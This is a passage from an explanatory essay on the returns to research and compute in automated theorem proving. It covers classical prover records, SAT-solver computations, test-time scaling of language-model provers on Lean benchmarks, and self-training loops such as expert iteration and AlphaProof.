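The time-leap experiment covers only two dates. The TPTP library has a more continuous record, but for first-order and higher-order provers rather than SAT solvers. It includes 25,325 problems suitable for comparison between November 2015 and June 2023. Provers could solve 19,762 of them (78 per cent) in 2015 and 20,227 (80 per cent) in 2023.

Most of the problems were already within reach in 2015, which is one reason a gain of two percentage points in almost eight years looks very small. Of the 5,563 that were not, at least one prover solved 1,009, or 18 per cent, at some time before the middle of 2023. The net gain is smaller because provers can also lose the ability to solve a problem. A change that helps a program on most problems may steer it away from the proof of another. Judging by these figures, the provers of 2023 failed on more than 500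 problems that earlier ones had solved.

TPTP also gives each problem a difficulty rating, the share of leading provers that fail to solve it. Average ratings fell clearly between 2011 and 2016 but were fairly flat after that. Progress was strongest before 2018, with some further signs of it in 2023. The time limit stayed at 300 seconds and the machines changed little, so this slowdown is in the returns to research, not to compute.

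Measuring those returns is difficult because the problems and the provers both change. Users keep adding problems to the library, and nobody can run every old prover on every new problem. The comparison therefore uses each added problem's first rating for the earlier years too. This affected 4,486 problems and may have made progress look slightly better than it was. Ratings can also rise when a prover with a new approach arrives, because its failures count toward the rating of every problem it can't solve, even if it is the first to solve some others.

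The progress that did occur came in jumps that are hard to predict from the years before them. In the largest group of first-order theorems, Vampire 4.2, released in 2017, solved 72 problems that no earlier prover had solved, thanks to changes in how it prepared a problem before the search. Vampire's developers had also connected it to a separate program for arithmetic, which helped raise the number of solved arithmetic problems from 915 to 1,009 between two editions of the library.

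Nobody knows for certain why progress slowed, and several of the possible reasons have little to do with ideas becoming harder to find:

- The developers of E, Vampire and iProver spent much of the period extending their programs to richer logical languages, which did little for problems in the old ones.
- A few excellent provers dominate the field, so a newcomer needs years of work to compete.
- Many researchers moved to machine learning on large collections of similar problems, and that work contributes little to a test on varied ones.
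- The annual competition may reward small improvements to existing programs over risky new approaches.

A slowdown with these causes could end if researchers changed their priorities. The library's records also don't measure how much research went into each year's provers, so they aren't enough to estimate r.

### Recent competitions

More recent evidence comes from CASC, the annual world championship. Its scores are not directly comparable between years because the organisers choose new problems each time. Under the rules in Sutcliffe (2026), *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*, problems must normally have difficulty ratings between 0.21 and 0.99. As provers improve, problems that become easy drop out and newly solved ones replace them, so a prover could improve every year and still get the same score.

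The organisers enter the previous year's winners and an old version of the prover Prover9 alongside the new programs to provide a fixed standard. In TPTP's results for the 2023 first-order theorem division, Vampire 4.8 solved 451 of 500 problems, the previous version of Vampire solved 448 and Prover9 solved 127. In TPTP's 2024 results, Vampire 4.9 solved 471, Vampire 4.8 solved 370 and Prover9 solved 131.

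One new version of Vampire solved three more problems than its predecessor, and the next solved 101 more. One program's score fell from 451 to 370 without any change to the program, which shows how much the choice of problems matters. The comparison with Prover9 is biased towards the new provers, because a problem normally becomes eligible only after at least one of the provers that TPTP tests has solved it.

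Vampire 5.0 solved 455 of the 500 first-order problems in 2025, according to TPTP. It also won all eight divisions, which TU Wien Informatics' *VAMPIRE Proves Itself* (2025) describes as the first clean sweep in the competition's history. TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026) reports that Vampire, which the university helps to develop, won every division again in July 2026, when there were four. These victories show that Vampire leads its rivals but not how fast it is improving, and they are consistent with the worry that newcomers find it hard to compete.

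### What large computations achieved

Averages over thousands of test problems say little about the rare theorem that justifies a very long run. The best-known example in classical theorem proving is the Robbins problem. In the 1930s the mathematician Herbert Robbins considered three equations and asked whether they are enough to define Boolean algebra, the set of rules that govern "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference when statements are joined by "or". With + for "or" and n for "not", the third is

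n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

Several eminent mathematicians failed to solve the Robbins problem. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) recounts how EQP, a prover developed by William McCune, solved it in October 1996 at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Earlier work had reduced the problem to whether there are always two elements C and D for which n(C + D) = n(C). EQP assumed that there are none and derived a contradiction, so the three equations are enough.

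The search took about a week on one processor and used a method that suited the problem. EQP was designed for equations, and its built-in handling of order and grouping meant it did not have to derive endless rearrangements of the same formula.

In TPTP's data for 2023, no general-purpose prover had yet solved the Robbins problem. The library's time limit is 300 seconds, whereas the first proof, 27 years earlier, took a week, about 2,000 times as long. Provers may therefore have progressed since then and still fail within the limit. Faster processors make up part of the difference in time, though perhaps not all of it. General provers have solved other old challenges. In 2019 E became the first program to prove a theorem in Alfred Tarski's system of geometry that a researcher had posed as a challenge for provers 30 years earlier.

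SAT solvers have made even larger computations worthwhile. The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether every whole number can be colored red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² have the same color. For example, 3, 4 and 5 can't all be the same color, because 9 + 16 = 25. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek showed that the numbers up to 7,824 can be colored this way but those up to 7,825 can't, so no coloring of all the whole numbers works.

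There are about 10²³⁵⁵ ways to color 7,825 numbers with two colors. Heule, Kullmann and Marek used 800 processor cores for about two days, equivalent to a little over four years on a single core. If each core had tested a billion colorings a second, together they could have tested every coloring of only 56 numbers in that time.

The proof used a method called cube-and-conquer. One program divides the problem into about a million cases by fixing the colors of a few well-chosen numbers, and a conflict-driven solver then deals with each case separately. Because the cases are independent, hundreds of processors can work on them at once with little waste. Rules designed for this problem helped the first program choose which numbers to fix. The proof takes up almost 200 terabytes, although a compressed file of 68 gigabytes is enough to reconstruct it.

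In 2017, Heule used the same approach to study how far you can color the whole numbers with five colors before some a + b = c must have all its numbers in one color. The question goes back to the mathematician Issai Schur.

With two colors, the answer is four. Suppose 1 is red. Then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, and 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4. So 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. The number 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, and it can't be blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

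The answer is 13 for three colors and 44 for four, and Heule found that it is 160 for five. His computation took about 14 years of processor time and produced a two-petabyte proof, ten times the size of the Pythagorean triples proof. A formally verified checker confirmed it.

Mathematicians had settled the case of four colors with a computer in the 1960s. That case requires a solver to exclude about 10²⁷ possible colorings of the first 45 numbers, while the case of five colors requires it to exclude about 3 × 10¹¹² colorings of the first 161. Settling the case of five colors took another half century of better machines and algorithms, but the final computation took only a week on 730 processor cores.

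## What more test-time compute buys language-model provers

A language-model prover can try a failed problem again because the model makes different guesses each time, whereas a classical prover normally gives the same result when it runs again with the same settings. A language-model prover can also use Lean's error messages to keep repairing one proof. Retrying and repairing both use test-time compute, the computation a system does on a problem after its training has ended.

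### Why repeated attempts bring less and less

Suppose a prover has a chance p of proving a theorem in one attempt, and its attempts are independent. It fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so its chance of succeeding at least once is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of proving a theorem, the chance of at least one proof is 27.5 per cent after 32 attempts and 47 per cent after 64. The second 32 attempts add less than the first because they help only if the first 32 all fail.

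Pass@k is the share of theorems in a collection that the prover solves at least once in k attempts. How it grows with k depends on how p varies across theorems. The table compares two invented collections of 60 theorems. In the first, every theorem has a 1 in 100 chance of being solved in one attempt. The second has ten theorems at each of six levels of difficulty, with chances of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on down to 1 in a million.

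| Attempts per theorem | Solved if all are equally hard | Solved if difficulty varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 | 7.6 |
| 100 | 38.0 | 17.4 |
| 1,000 | 60.0 | 27.4 |
| 10,000 | 60.0 | 37.4 |

When theorems vary in difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about ten solved theorems, or about three per doubling. After 1,000 attempts, the prover has solved nearly every theorem with at least a 1 in 100 chance of success per attempt, and almost none of those with a 1 in 100,000 chance. Most new solutions come from the narrow range in between. The total number solved rises in a straight line when plotted against doublings, although the chance of having solved any single theorem does not.

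Proof search tends to produce this kind of spread. If a model picks a useful step half the time, a proof that is ten steps longer is about 1,000 times less likely to be found. Theorems whose proof lengths are evenly spread therefore have chances of being proved that are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, and the slow curve is another form of the formula n = ln B / ln b. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues described this pattern early on for language models in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024).

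In *Pythagoras-Prover*, Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested a specialised 32-billion-parameter model on PutnamBench, which has 672 formal problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. The model solved 48 problems with 32 attempts at each, 59 with 64 and 93 with 2,048. The first doubling added 11 problems, and the next five added an average of about seven each. With 64 times as many attempts, the model solved slightly less than twice as many problems.

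The curves are even flatter on miniF2F, an easier test set. Among the specialised models listed in *HILBERT* (Varambally, Voice and colleagues, 2025), the Self-play Theorem Prover solved 65.0 per cent of problems with 3,200 attempts and 67.6 per cent with 25,600, a gain of less than one point per doubling. Goedel-Prover-V2 rose from 74.6 per cent with four attempts to 92.2 per cent with 8,192, about 1.6 points per doubling.

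A flat curve doesn't show that the remaining problems are impossible for the model. A prover with a 1-in-1,000 chance of success on each attempt will fail 1,000 times in a row 37 per cent of the time. But the user pays for every failed attempt, and beyond some point the money is better spent on a different model or method.

### What the last few problems cost

An attempt used to mean writing one proof from beginning to end, but in newer systems it can last for days. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, describes one successful attempt that took 1,123 rounds of work. The study therefore measures test-time compute by its cost at AI companies' list prices for their models.

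The h1 system gives a general-purpose language model a Lean file with a statement to prove. The model edits the file, and Lean returns errors and unfinished goals after every edit. The model can also search Lean's mathematical library and test fragments of a proof. When a separate checker rejects a submission, the model receives a summary of the findings so far and continues from the current file. The loop stops when the checker accepts a proof or the money runs out. The system includes no instructions for dividing up the problem.

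With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 of the 672 PutnamBench problems with one attempt each, and solved the last two with eight further attempts at each. Moalla and colleagues give the average cost, including failures, at several spending limits, and the table is calculated from those averages.

| Problems solved | Total cost | Cost of each additional solution |
|---|---|---|
| 588 | $3,500 | $6 |
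| 642 | $4,500 | $17 |
| 670 | $6,200 | $61 |
| 672 | $12,000 | $2,900 |

The last two problems cost almost as much as the other 670 together. Part of that jump came from an error in the formal statement of one of them rather than the problem's difficulty. After PutnamBench's maintainers corrected the statement, seven of eight new attempts at that problem succeeded, compared with only one of eight on the other. The total cost assumes that all eight attempts stop as soon as one succeeds.

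Even without the last row, the 28 solutions that bring the total to 670 took, on average, ten times as much compute each as the first 588.

### Moving along a curve and moving to a new one

Formal Conjectures is a collection of research conjectures stated in Lean. Moalla and colleagues tested h1 on 100 of them that mathematicians had already settled, though not necessarily in Lean. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 66 with a limit of $25 per problem and 73 with a limit of $150. Raising the limit sixfold added seven solutions, or about 2.7 per doubling.

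Those gains come from raising Gemini's spending limit. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol solved 66 problems with a limit below $9 and eventually solved 78. If Gemini kept gaining 2.7 solutions each time its limit doubled, it would need a limit of about $540 to solve 78.

Comparing the models by cost understates the improvement, because AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and GPT-5.6 Sol's tokens cost two and a half times as much as Gemini's at standard rates. A $9 limit therefore buys only about a seventh as many GPT-5.6 Sol tokens as $25 buys of Gemini's. The gap was also large on FATE-X, a set of 100 algebra problems at or above the level of a doctoral exam, where GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 at $38 per problem and Gemini solved 81 at $113 per problem.

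A company has to train the new model before anyone can get the new curve, and these figures count only what a user pays to run it. Training similarly reduced the search AlphaProof needed to solve a given share of olympiad problems. Returns diminish when the model is held fixed, but always using the latest model may cut the cost of a given result severalfold within months.

New models don't always bring such a large shift. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested general models on 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The share resolved rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in spending and had not clearly levelled off at $200 per conjecture. On a random subset of 100, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 resolved 43 to 44 per cent, only a few points more than the previous generation.

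A gain of ten points per tenfold increase in budget is three points per doubling, so a three-point lead on these conjectures is about what a prover would gain by doubling its budget.

### One long attempt or several short ones

When a prover makes independent attempts at a proof, each attempt starts without the lemmas proved in earlier ones. Suppose a proof needs three difficult lemmas and each try at a lemma succeeds one time in ten. A prover that keeps every lemma it has proved needs 30 tries on average, while one that starts again after each failure needs 1,110, because it must prove all three in a row.

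Starting again is better when an attempt can go badly wrong early on. Moalla and colleagues imagine a prover that has an 80 per cent chance of finding a proof for $1, a 10 per cent chance of finding one for $100, and a 10 per cent chance of spending $100 and failing. A single attempt succeeds 90 per cent of the time and costs $20.80 on average. Two parallel attempts that both stop at the first proof succeed 99 per cent of the time and cost $9.92 on average, because at least one usually succeeds quickly and stops the other before it becomes expensive. Classical provers that switch between strategies benefit in much the same way.

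Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus offers a test of both approaches on open problems. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes two main versions of the system. In the basic version, several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro work separately, each revising a proof in response to the errors Lean reports. The full version keeps a shared pool of partial proofs, has another model rank them, and can use AlphaProof to fill gaps.

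The full version attempted 353 open problems from the collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. The basic version later solved the same nine, but it cost more on the harder ones.

Moalla and colleagues then ran h1 with the same model on six of these problems. The table covers the five that all three systems solved at least once.

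| Method | Average success rate | Average cost of a successful search |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic version, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full version, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

The last column excludes the cost of failed searches, which Google DeepMind did not publish, and the full version's spending on AlphaProof. For h1 alone, the cost of failed searches can be included. One long attempt then reaches a success rate of 82.5 per cent for $138, while three attempts need $202 to match it. With larger budgets, repeated attempts achieve higher success rates than any single attempt.

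All sixteen of h1's attempts at the sixth problem, Erdős problem 125, failed. With that problem included, a single attempt succeeds 69 per cent of the time for h1 and 72 per cent for the full AlphaProof Nexus. AlphaProof Nexus had already solved these problems, so the results can't show how either system would do on a random open problem.

A long attempt helps only if the model can use what it has learned. When Moalla and colleagues removed the summaries between rounds, the inexpensive model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 554 PutnamBench problems instead of 598, and reaching 554 cost nearly three times as much. The length of each round also matters. On a set of 100 PutnamBench problems, a smaller Gemini model solved 50 when it had to summarise after every step, 72 when it summarised every ten steps, and 60 when it summarised every 200. Frequent summaries lose useful detail, and very long records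 seem to make the model less effective.

### Competition problems and open problems

PutnamBench can now measure almost nothing except cost. h1 and two other systems have solved all 672 problems, so a better prover can't get a higher score. Some of this success may also come from memorized solutions. The problems are from past competitions, many with published solutions, and companies rarely disclose their training data.

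Newer exams are a better check. The 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad took place after GPT-5.6 Sol was released, and h1 using that model solved all six problems for about $8 each.

The results on open problems were very different. Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on 236 targets that Formal Conjectures listed as open, and it settled eight. One of the eight concerns W(k), the smallest number N such that, however you color the numbers from 1 to N red or blue, k evenly spaced numbers share a color. The new proof shows that W(k) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 2ᵏ.

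h1 settled 3.4 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent on PutnamBench. AlphaProof Nexus settled 2.5 per cent of its Erdős problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 open Erdős problems, all hard and interesting enough that a person could publish a solution in a leading journal. Each attempt cost $300 and 3 per cent succeeded, so a solution cost roughly $10,000. Additional attempts solved more problems, but 63 of the 68 remain open. Only the newest model in the test solved any.

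The OEIS conjectures were also open, yet Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 30 per cent of them with a limit of $50 per conjecture. Adamczewski thinks most had received little attention from mathematicians. One author proposed 37 per cent of them, and for almost half, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references. An open problem can be one that many people have failed to solve or an easy one that nobody has tried, so we learn little from a count of solved problems unless we know how the testers chose them.

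Success rates on open problems are also low partly because each problem leaves the set once it is solved, so the hardest remain. Provers can therefore improve steadily while their scores stay flat, as in the CASC competition, where the problems also change.

Errors in the formal statements also complicate the results. h1 found a short disproof of a version of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous statement about the shape of spaces, because the Lean statement left out a condition. Two of h1's eight successes needed corrected statements before they counted. Finding these errors helps the people who maintain the collection.

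The largest reported use of test-time compute in mathematics is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow in three dimensions always have smooth solutions. OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026. According to Moalla and colleagues, about 10,000 AI agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, that is about a century of agent time.

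For now, it is safer to treat the result as OpenAI's claim, although Moalla and colleagues call it a resolution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, requires publication and then waits at least two years to see whether mathematicians accept the proof. It can't confirm this one before late 2028.

Even if the proof is correct, one success doesn't show how much the number of agents mattered, or whether 1,000 would have been enough. Adamczewski complained that companies making earlier announcements of this kind had not disclosed which problems their systems failed to solve, so outsiders couldn't work out a success rate or an average cost.

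### General models and specialised provers

Until recently, a general model needed a specialised prover to do well in Lean. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone solved only 49.1 per cent of miniF2F, even with 16,384 attempts. Varambally and colleagues' system, Hilbert, combined it with Goedel-Prover-V2. The general model plans the proof and splits it into smaller goals, and the specialised model tries to prove each one. If a goal is too hard, Hilbert splits it again. Hilbert solved 99.2 per cent of miniF2F.

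The record on PutnamBench shows how the balance has changed. The number of problems in the set has varied slightly over time.

| System | Type of model | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play Theorem Prover, 3,200 attempts | specialised | 8 of 644 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | specialised | 47 |
| Pythagoras-Prover, 2,048 attempts | specialised | 93 of 672 |
| Seed-Prover | specialised | 50.4% |
| Hilbert | general and specialised | 462 of 660 |
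| Goedel-Architect, four attempts | general | 597 of 672 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | general | 598 of 672 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | general | 670 of 672 |

Costs have also fallen, although the estimates are rough. *Beyond the Library* (2026) puts DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at about $18 per problem, or about $260 per problem solved. The corresponding figure for h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash is $1.21. Estimates for Hilbert range from $39 per problem for the general model alone to $244 for the whole system.

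Goedel-Architect uses general models but prescribes how they work. It plans the lemmas a proof needs and assigns each to a separate agent. Moalla and colleagues found that h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash matched Goedel-Architect's four-attempt result in a single attempt, at $1.08 per problem instead of $1.47. Goedel-Architect's developers had compared their system with a simpler loop that solved 54.5 per cent of a sample of 200 problems in 32 attempts. With the same model, h1 solved 89 per cent of the full set in one attempt. The weak comparison had made planning look more necessary than it was.

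Adamczewski reached a similar conclusion with the OEIS conjectures. A general model with a few basic tools resolved 147 of the 492, compared with 44 for the full AlphaProof Nexus at a similar cost. This comparison is less controlled, because the general model, Claude Opus 4.8, came out about three months after the model inside AlphaProof Nexus. Adamczewski also found that the models did no better with 476,000 mathematics papers to consult or with a more complex way of organising their work.

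Both studies connect this to the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's claim that general methods that use more computation eventually beat systems built around human expertise. Newer models may already plan, split goals and change direction when needed. If so, a program that forces these steps adds overhead with little benefit.

Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with more specialised systems on 707 problems and found two that only the specialised system solved when both used a comparable model. One is a theorem about groups of permutations, which a system called MerLean broke into 32 parts and proved in a little over three hours. Using the same model, h1 failed in eleven attempts that took 255 hours and cost $6,000, but it later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol.

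The other is Erdős problem 125. Take the whole numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, and the whole numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. The problem asks whether the sums of one number from each set make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N as N grows. The full AlphaProof Nexus proved that they don't. In the run that Tsoukalas and colleagues describe, AlphaProof proved all but one of the intermediate goals. Gemini split the remaining goal into three lemmas, and AlphaProof then finished the proof.

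All sixteen of h1's attempts at problem 125 ended because Lean took too long to respond, which Moalla and colleagues regard as a fault in the interface. They may be right, but the basic version of AlphaProof Nexus also struggled with the problem, while the full version solved it in half its attempts. The full version's specialised parts seem to have helped, at least on this problem.

*CAM-Bench* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of 1,000 Lean targets made from applied mathematics textbook exercises, gives more reason for caution. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved 11.7 per cent with 32 separate attempts and 44 per cent when it could respond to Lean's feedback. Two systems designed for formal proof, M2F and Aristotle, solved 71.5 and 62.5 per cent of a random sample of 200, with up to eight hours per exercise. Because the comparison did not hold the model or the cost fixed, we can't tell whether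 the systems' design or their resources made the difference.

Calling h1 a "simple loop" also understates the human work in it. Moalla and colleagues compared it with AxProverBase, another simple loop, which makes the model rewrite the whole proof after each round of feedback. With the same model and a limit of $20 per problem, AxProverBase solved 18 of 100 PutnamBench problems and h1 solved 69. On one problem, AxProverBase spent its entire $20 on 287 versions, 175 of which failed because they tried to load a library file incorrectly. h1 solved the same problem for 15 cents with 20 small edits. Good engineering can therefore improve results more than a very large increase in compute, even when it includes no mathematical advice.

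Specialised models are still useful where cost matters most. At estimated prices, the specialised model Leanstral 1.5 was the cheapest way to solve up to 72 of the same 100 problems, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was better for solving more than that. Leang and colleagues found that, on miniF2F with 32 attempts, their 4-billion-parameter prover beat DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about 167 times larger.

For the hardest problems, however, the best language-model provers now use general-purpose models. The model that writes the proofs also writes software and answers letters, and only Lean and the tools around it are specific to proof. Much of the recent progress therefore came from companies that trained general models for other purposes. Because that work happened outside theorem proving, even a sudden improvement of this kind is not evidence that provers are accelerating themselves.

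## Whether provers that learn from their own proofs compound or level off

The nearest thing to self-improvement in a narrow prover is training on its own proofs. The usual method, called expert iteration, repeats four steps:

1. The prover attempts every problem in a collection, often many times.
2. A checker such as Lean accepts or rejects each attempt.
3. The developers train the network on the accepted proofs, which makes it more likely to suggest the steps that worked.
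4. The retrained network attempts the collection again.

The loop improves the network's guesses, which lowers the prover's effective branching factor. It doesn't change the network's size or design, the training method, the search program or the collection of problems. Unlike the compiler that translates itself, a prover can find something new in its second round, because better guesses let it find longer proofs, which it can then train on.

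Suppose two provers can each make 1,000 attempts per theorem and pick a useful step half the time, so they can find proofs of about ten steps. The invented figures below show how they might develop.

| Round | Prover A: useful steps | Prover A: proof length | Prover B: useful steps | Prover B: proof length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10.0 | 50% | 10.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 13.5 | 60% | 13.5 |
| 2 | 70% | 19.4 | 64% | 15.5 |
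| 3 | 80% | 31.0 | 65.8% | 16.5 |
| 4 | 90% | 65.6 | 66.7% | 17.0 |

Provers A and B are identical after one round. A then accelerates, with gains in proof length of 36, 43, 60 and 112 per cent, while B levels off. They diverge because the share of its remaining bad guesses that each prover eliminates per round rises from 20 per cent to 50 for A and falls from 20 per cent to 2.5 for B. Both run the same loop, so we can tell which of them a real prover resembles only from its record.

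### The early record

Josef Urban built an early loop of this kind around classical provers in 2007. His system, MaLARea, worked with large libraries of mathematics, where a prover that starts with thousands of known facts struggles to find a proof among their many consequences. MaLARea recorded which facts each finished proof needed and used this to predict which facts would help with the remaining problems. It updated its predictions and tried again after each round that produced new proofs. When a round produced none, it allowed more time or more facts per problem, so further progress then depended on extra computation.

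In 2018 Cezary Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues published results for every round of a similar loop. Their prover used reinforcement learning to learn, from the success or failure of its earlier searches, which step to try next and how likely a partial proof was to succeed. The number of inference steps per problem stayed the same throughout.

| Round | Training problems solved (of 29,272) | Unseen problems solved (of 3,252) |
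|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,325 | 1,354 |
| 2 | 13,749 | 1,519 |
| 3 | 14,155 | 1,566 |
| 4 | 14,363 | 1,595 |
| 5 | 14,403 | 1,624 |
| 10 | 14,487 | 1,621 |

The second round added 1,424 training problems, the third 406, the fourth 208 and the fifth 40. The next five rounds added only 84 in total, so the prover's record looks like prover B's. The loop was still well worth running, because at its best the prover solved 42 per cent more unseen problems than a comparable prover without learning.

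OpenAI's 2022 prover, by Stanislas Polu and colleagues, applied expert iteration to a language model, alternating between search and training. This worked far better than search alone for the same amount of computation. With eight attempts per problem, the prover solved 35.5 per cent of the validation half of miniF2F after one round and 41.2 per cent after nine, an average gain of about 0.7 percentage points per round. Some of that gain came from a few hundred extra practice problems that people had written in Lean. On the test half, Hubert and colleagues reported its best result as 36.6 per cent.

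### Why a fixed set of problems runs dry

*Designing Game of Theorems* (2019) uses a simple example to illustrate how a prover's progress can level off. Two slightly different versions of a prover compete to prove more theorems from a fixed list, and the developers keep the winner. The list contains 100 theorems from an existing library and Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742. Improvement stops once a version can prove the 100 theorems, because no small change would enable it to prove Goldbach's conjecture as well and beat the current version.

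Many training programs now try to select problems of the right difficulty. Leang and colleagues give their prover eight tries at each problem and use only those it solves between one and five times. If the tries are independent, the chance that a problem qualifies is as follows.

| Chance of a proof per try | Chance that the problem qualifies |
|---|---|
| 99% | 0.005% |
| 90% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 85% |
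| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% |

As the prover improves, problems move up the table and those at the top stop being useful, so the loop needs a steady supply of harder problems from lower down. If the collection has a gap in difficulty, like the one between the 100 theorems and Goldbach's conjecture, the prover runs out of useful problems when it reaches the gap.

AlphaProof's training program uses weights instead of a strict filter to pick which problem to attempt next. According to the supplement by Hubert and colleagues, a problem with mixed recent results has a weight of 1, one still unsolved after eight attempts has a weight of 0.1, and one proved twelve times in a row has a weight of 0.001. The program also searches longer on difficult problems, starting with 250 steps of simulated search and adding 17 per cent for each recent failure, up to 16,000 steps.

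More computation can keep a prover learning from its own proofs for a while, but the amount needed is large. *InternLM2.5-StepProver* (2024) describes a search that took more than 20,000 processor-days, or about 55 years on one processor, and proved or disproved 17 per cent of Lean-Workbook-Plus, a large set of problems translated into Lean from ordinary language. The number of problems solved followed a log-linear trend in both processor time and proof length, much like the trend for a fixed prover given more attempts.

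### Provers that write their own problems

In a board game such as Go, a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength. A theorem doesn't get harder when the prover improves, so someone or something has to keep supplying harder ones.

Dong and Ma (2025) argue in *STP* that ordinary expert iteration quickly plateaus because correct proofs are scarce. In their Self-play Theorem Prover, one language model acts as both a conjecturer, which writes new statements, and a prover, which tries to prove them. They train the conjecturer on statements that the prover could only just prove, so it writes harder ones as the prover improves.

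The self-play system generated 51.3 billion tokens during training and proved 28.5 per cent of the statements in LeanWorkbook, more than double the best previous result from expert iteration, 13.1 per cent. The final score doesn't show whether the later rounds added more than the earlier ones.

A conjecturer can also produce problems that are difficult but useless. It could ask for the product of two ten-digit numbers, then of two eleven-digit numbers, and so on indefinitely, without teaching the prover a new idea. Dong and Ma used filters to remove needlessly complicated statements. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) notes that the conjectures from Dong and Ma's system also tend to cluster around a few topics, even when the starting statements are varied, and that the constantly changing training data can make training unstable.

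Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse when a prover that learns from its own proofs can keep improving. They model theorems as a network, linking two theorems if every prover of the kind under study has nearly the same chance of proving either. A simple conjecturer moves at random from a theorem to one linked to it. Chen and Li prove that the number of theorems the prover can prove grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the network is well connected. A network is well connected if, for any finite set of theorems, at least a fixed share of the set's links lead outside it.

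How quickly the prover improves depends on the shape of the network of theorems. Suppose it starts with one theorem and each round adds all the neighbors of those it can already prove. If the network is a tree in which every theorem has three neighbors, the prover can prove 4, 10, 22 and then 46 theorems, roughly doubling each time. If the theorems are arranged like the squares of an endless chessboard, with four neighbors each, it can prove 5, 13, 25 and then 41, and the percentage growth falls each round. Nobody knows which of these networks real mathematics resembles more.

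Even exponential growth in this model is steady rather than self-accelerating, equivalent to r = 1. The proof also assumes that training always produces a prover that solves most of the new problems, but a network of fixed size might eventually fail to do so. Near-duplicates can also quickly raise a count of theorems, so Chen and Li propose a conjecturer that favors variety, measured by how many theorems lie within a few links of something the prover can already prove.

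Leang and colleagues generated variants of known problems in a more controlled way. They had a language model write several for each of about 800,000 statements: a simpler version, a more general one, a useful lemma, a single step of the proof and a rewording. Their prover then wrote the proofs, which they did not check in Lean, to save time. When they later tested 2,000 of these proofs, 87.8 per cent were valid.

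They also found that reinforcement learning only modestly improved a model already trained on the original collection. They thought the collection was good enough to leave little room for improvement. Its proofs came largely from Goedel-Prover-V2, an earlier prover, so the new prover may have started with much of the benefit of an earlier loop.

### AlphaProof's main training loop

Google DeepMind gave AlphaProof a far larger supply of problems. Few problems are written in Lean, but many are written in ordinary language, so Hubert and colleagues trained a version of Gemini to translate them. The model translated each of about 1 million problems in several ways, producing about 80 million Lean statements.

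Many of the translations were wrong. In a test on 50 olympiad problems, the translator's first attempt was right 60 per cent of the time. But a wrong translation is still a precise statement, and AlphaProof can learn from it by proving or disproving it. The training program picks at random which to attempt.

AlphaProof also helped to improve the translator. For some problems, an expert had already written a correct Lean version, and a fast version of AlphaProof tried to prove the machine's translation equivalent to it. Each success became a new training example for the translator. This expanded the translator's training set from roughly 7,000 examples to 70,000, and the developers used the improved translator to produce more problems for AlphaProof. The loop therefore improved part of its own problem supply, which stays fixed in simple expert iteration, although people still supplied the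 original problems.

AlphaProof's network has 3 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. After general training on code and mathematics, it learned from 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs, which took about 10 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). Translating the problems into Lean took about 100,000 TPU-days, more than the 80,000 used by the main loop, in which the network learned from those problems.

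During AlphaProof's main training loop, the share of problems it had proved or disproved rose steadily until only a small fraction remained undecided. Its scores on unseen problems rose too. But the share of problems settled has to flatten as it approaches 100 per cent, so it could fail to show an acceleration in the prover's underlying ability.

*Bourbaki* (2025) describes a similar approach in an earlier prover, Goedel-Prover, whose developers also translated problems automatically and then trained a series of provers, each of which learned from the proofs its predecessors had found.

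### Training on variants of one problem

When AlphaProof can't solve a problem by search, it can run a smaller version of the training loop on that problem alone. Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. It then bases further variants on the most promising ones, for up to 15 rounds. This produces hundreds of thousands of variants, and a copy of AlphaProof trains on them while still attempting the original problem.

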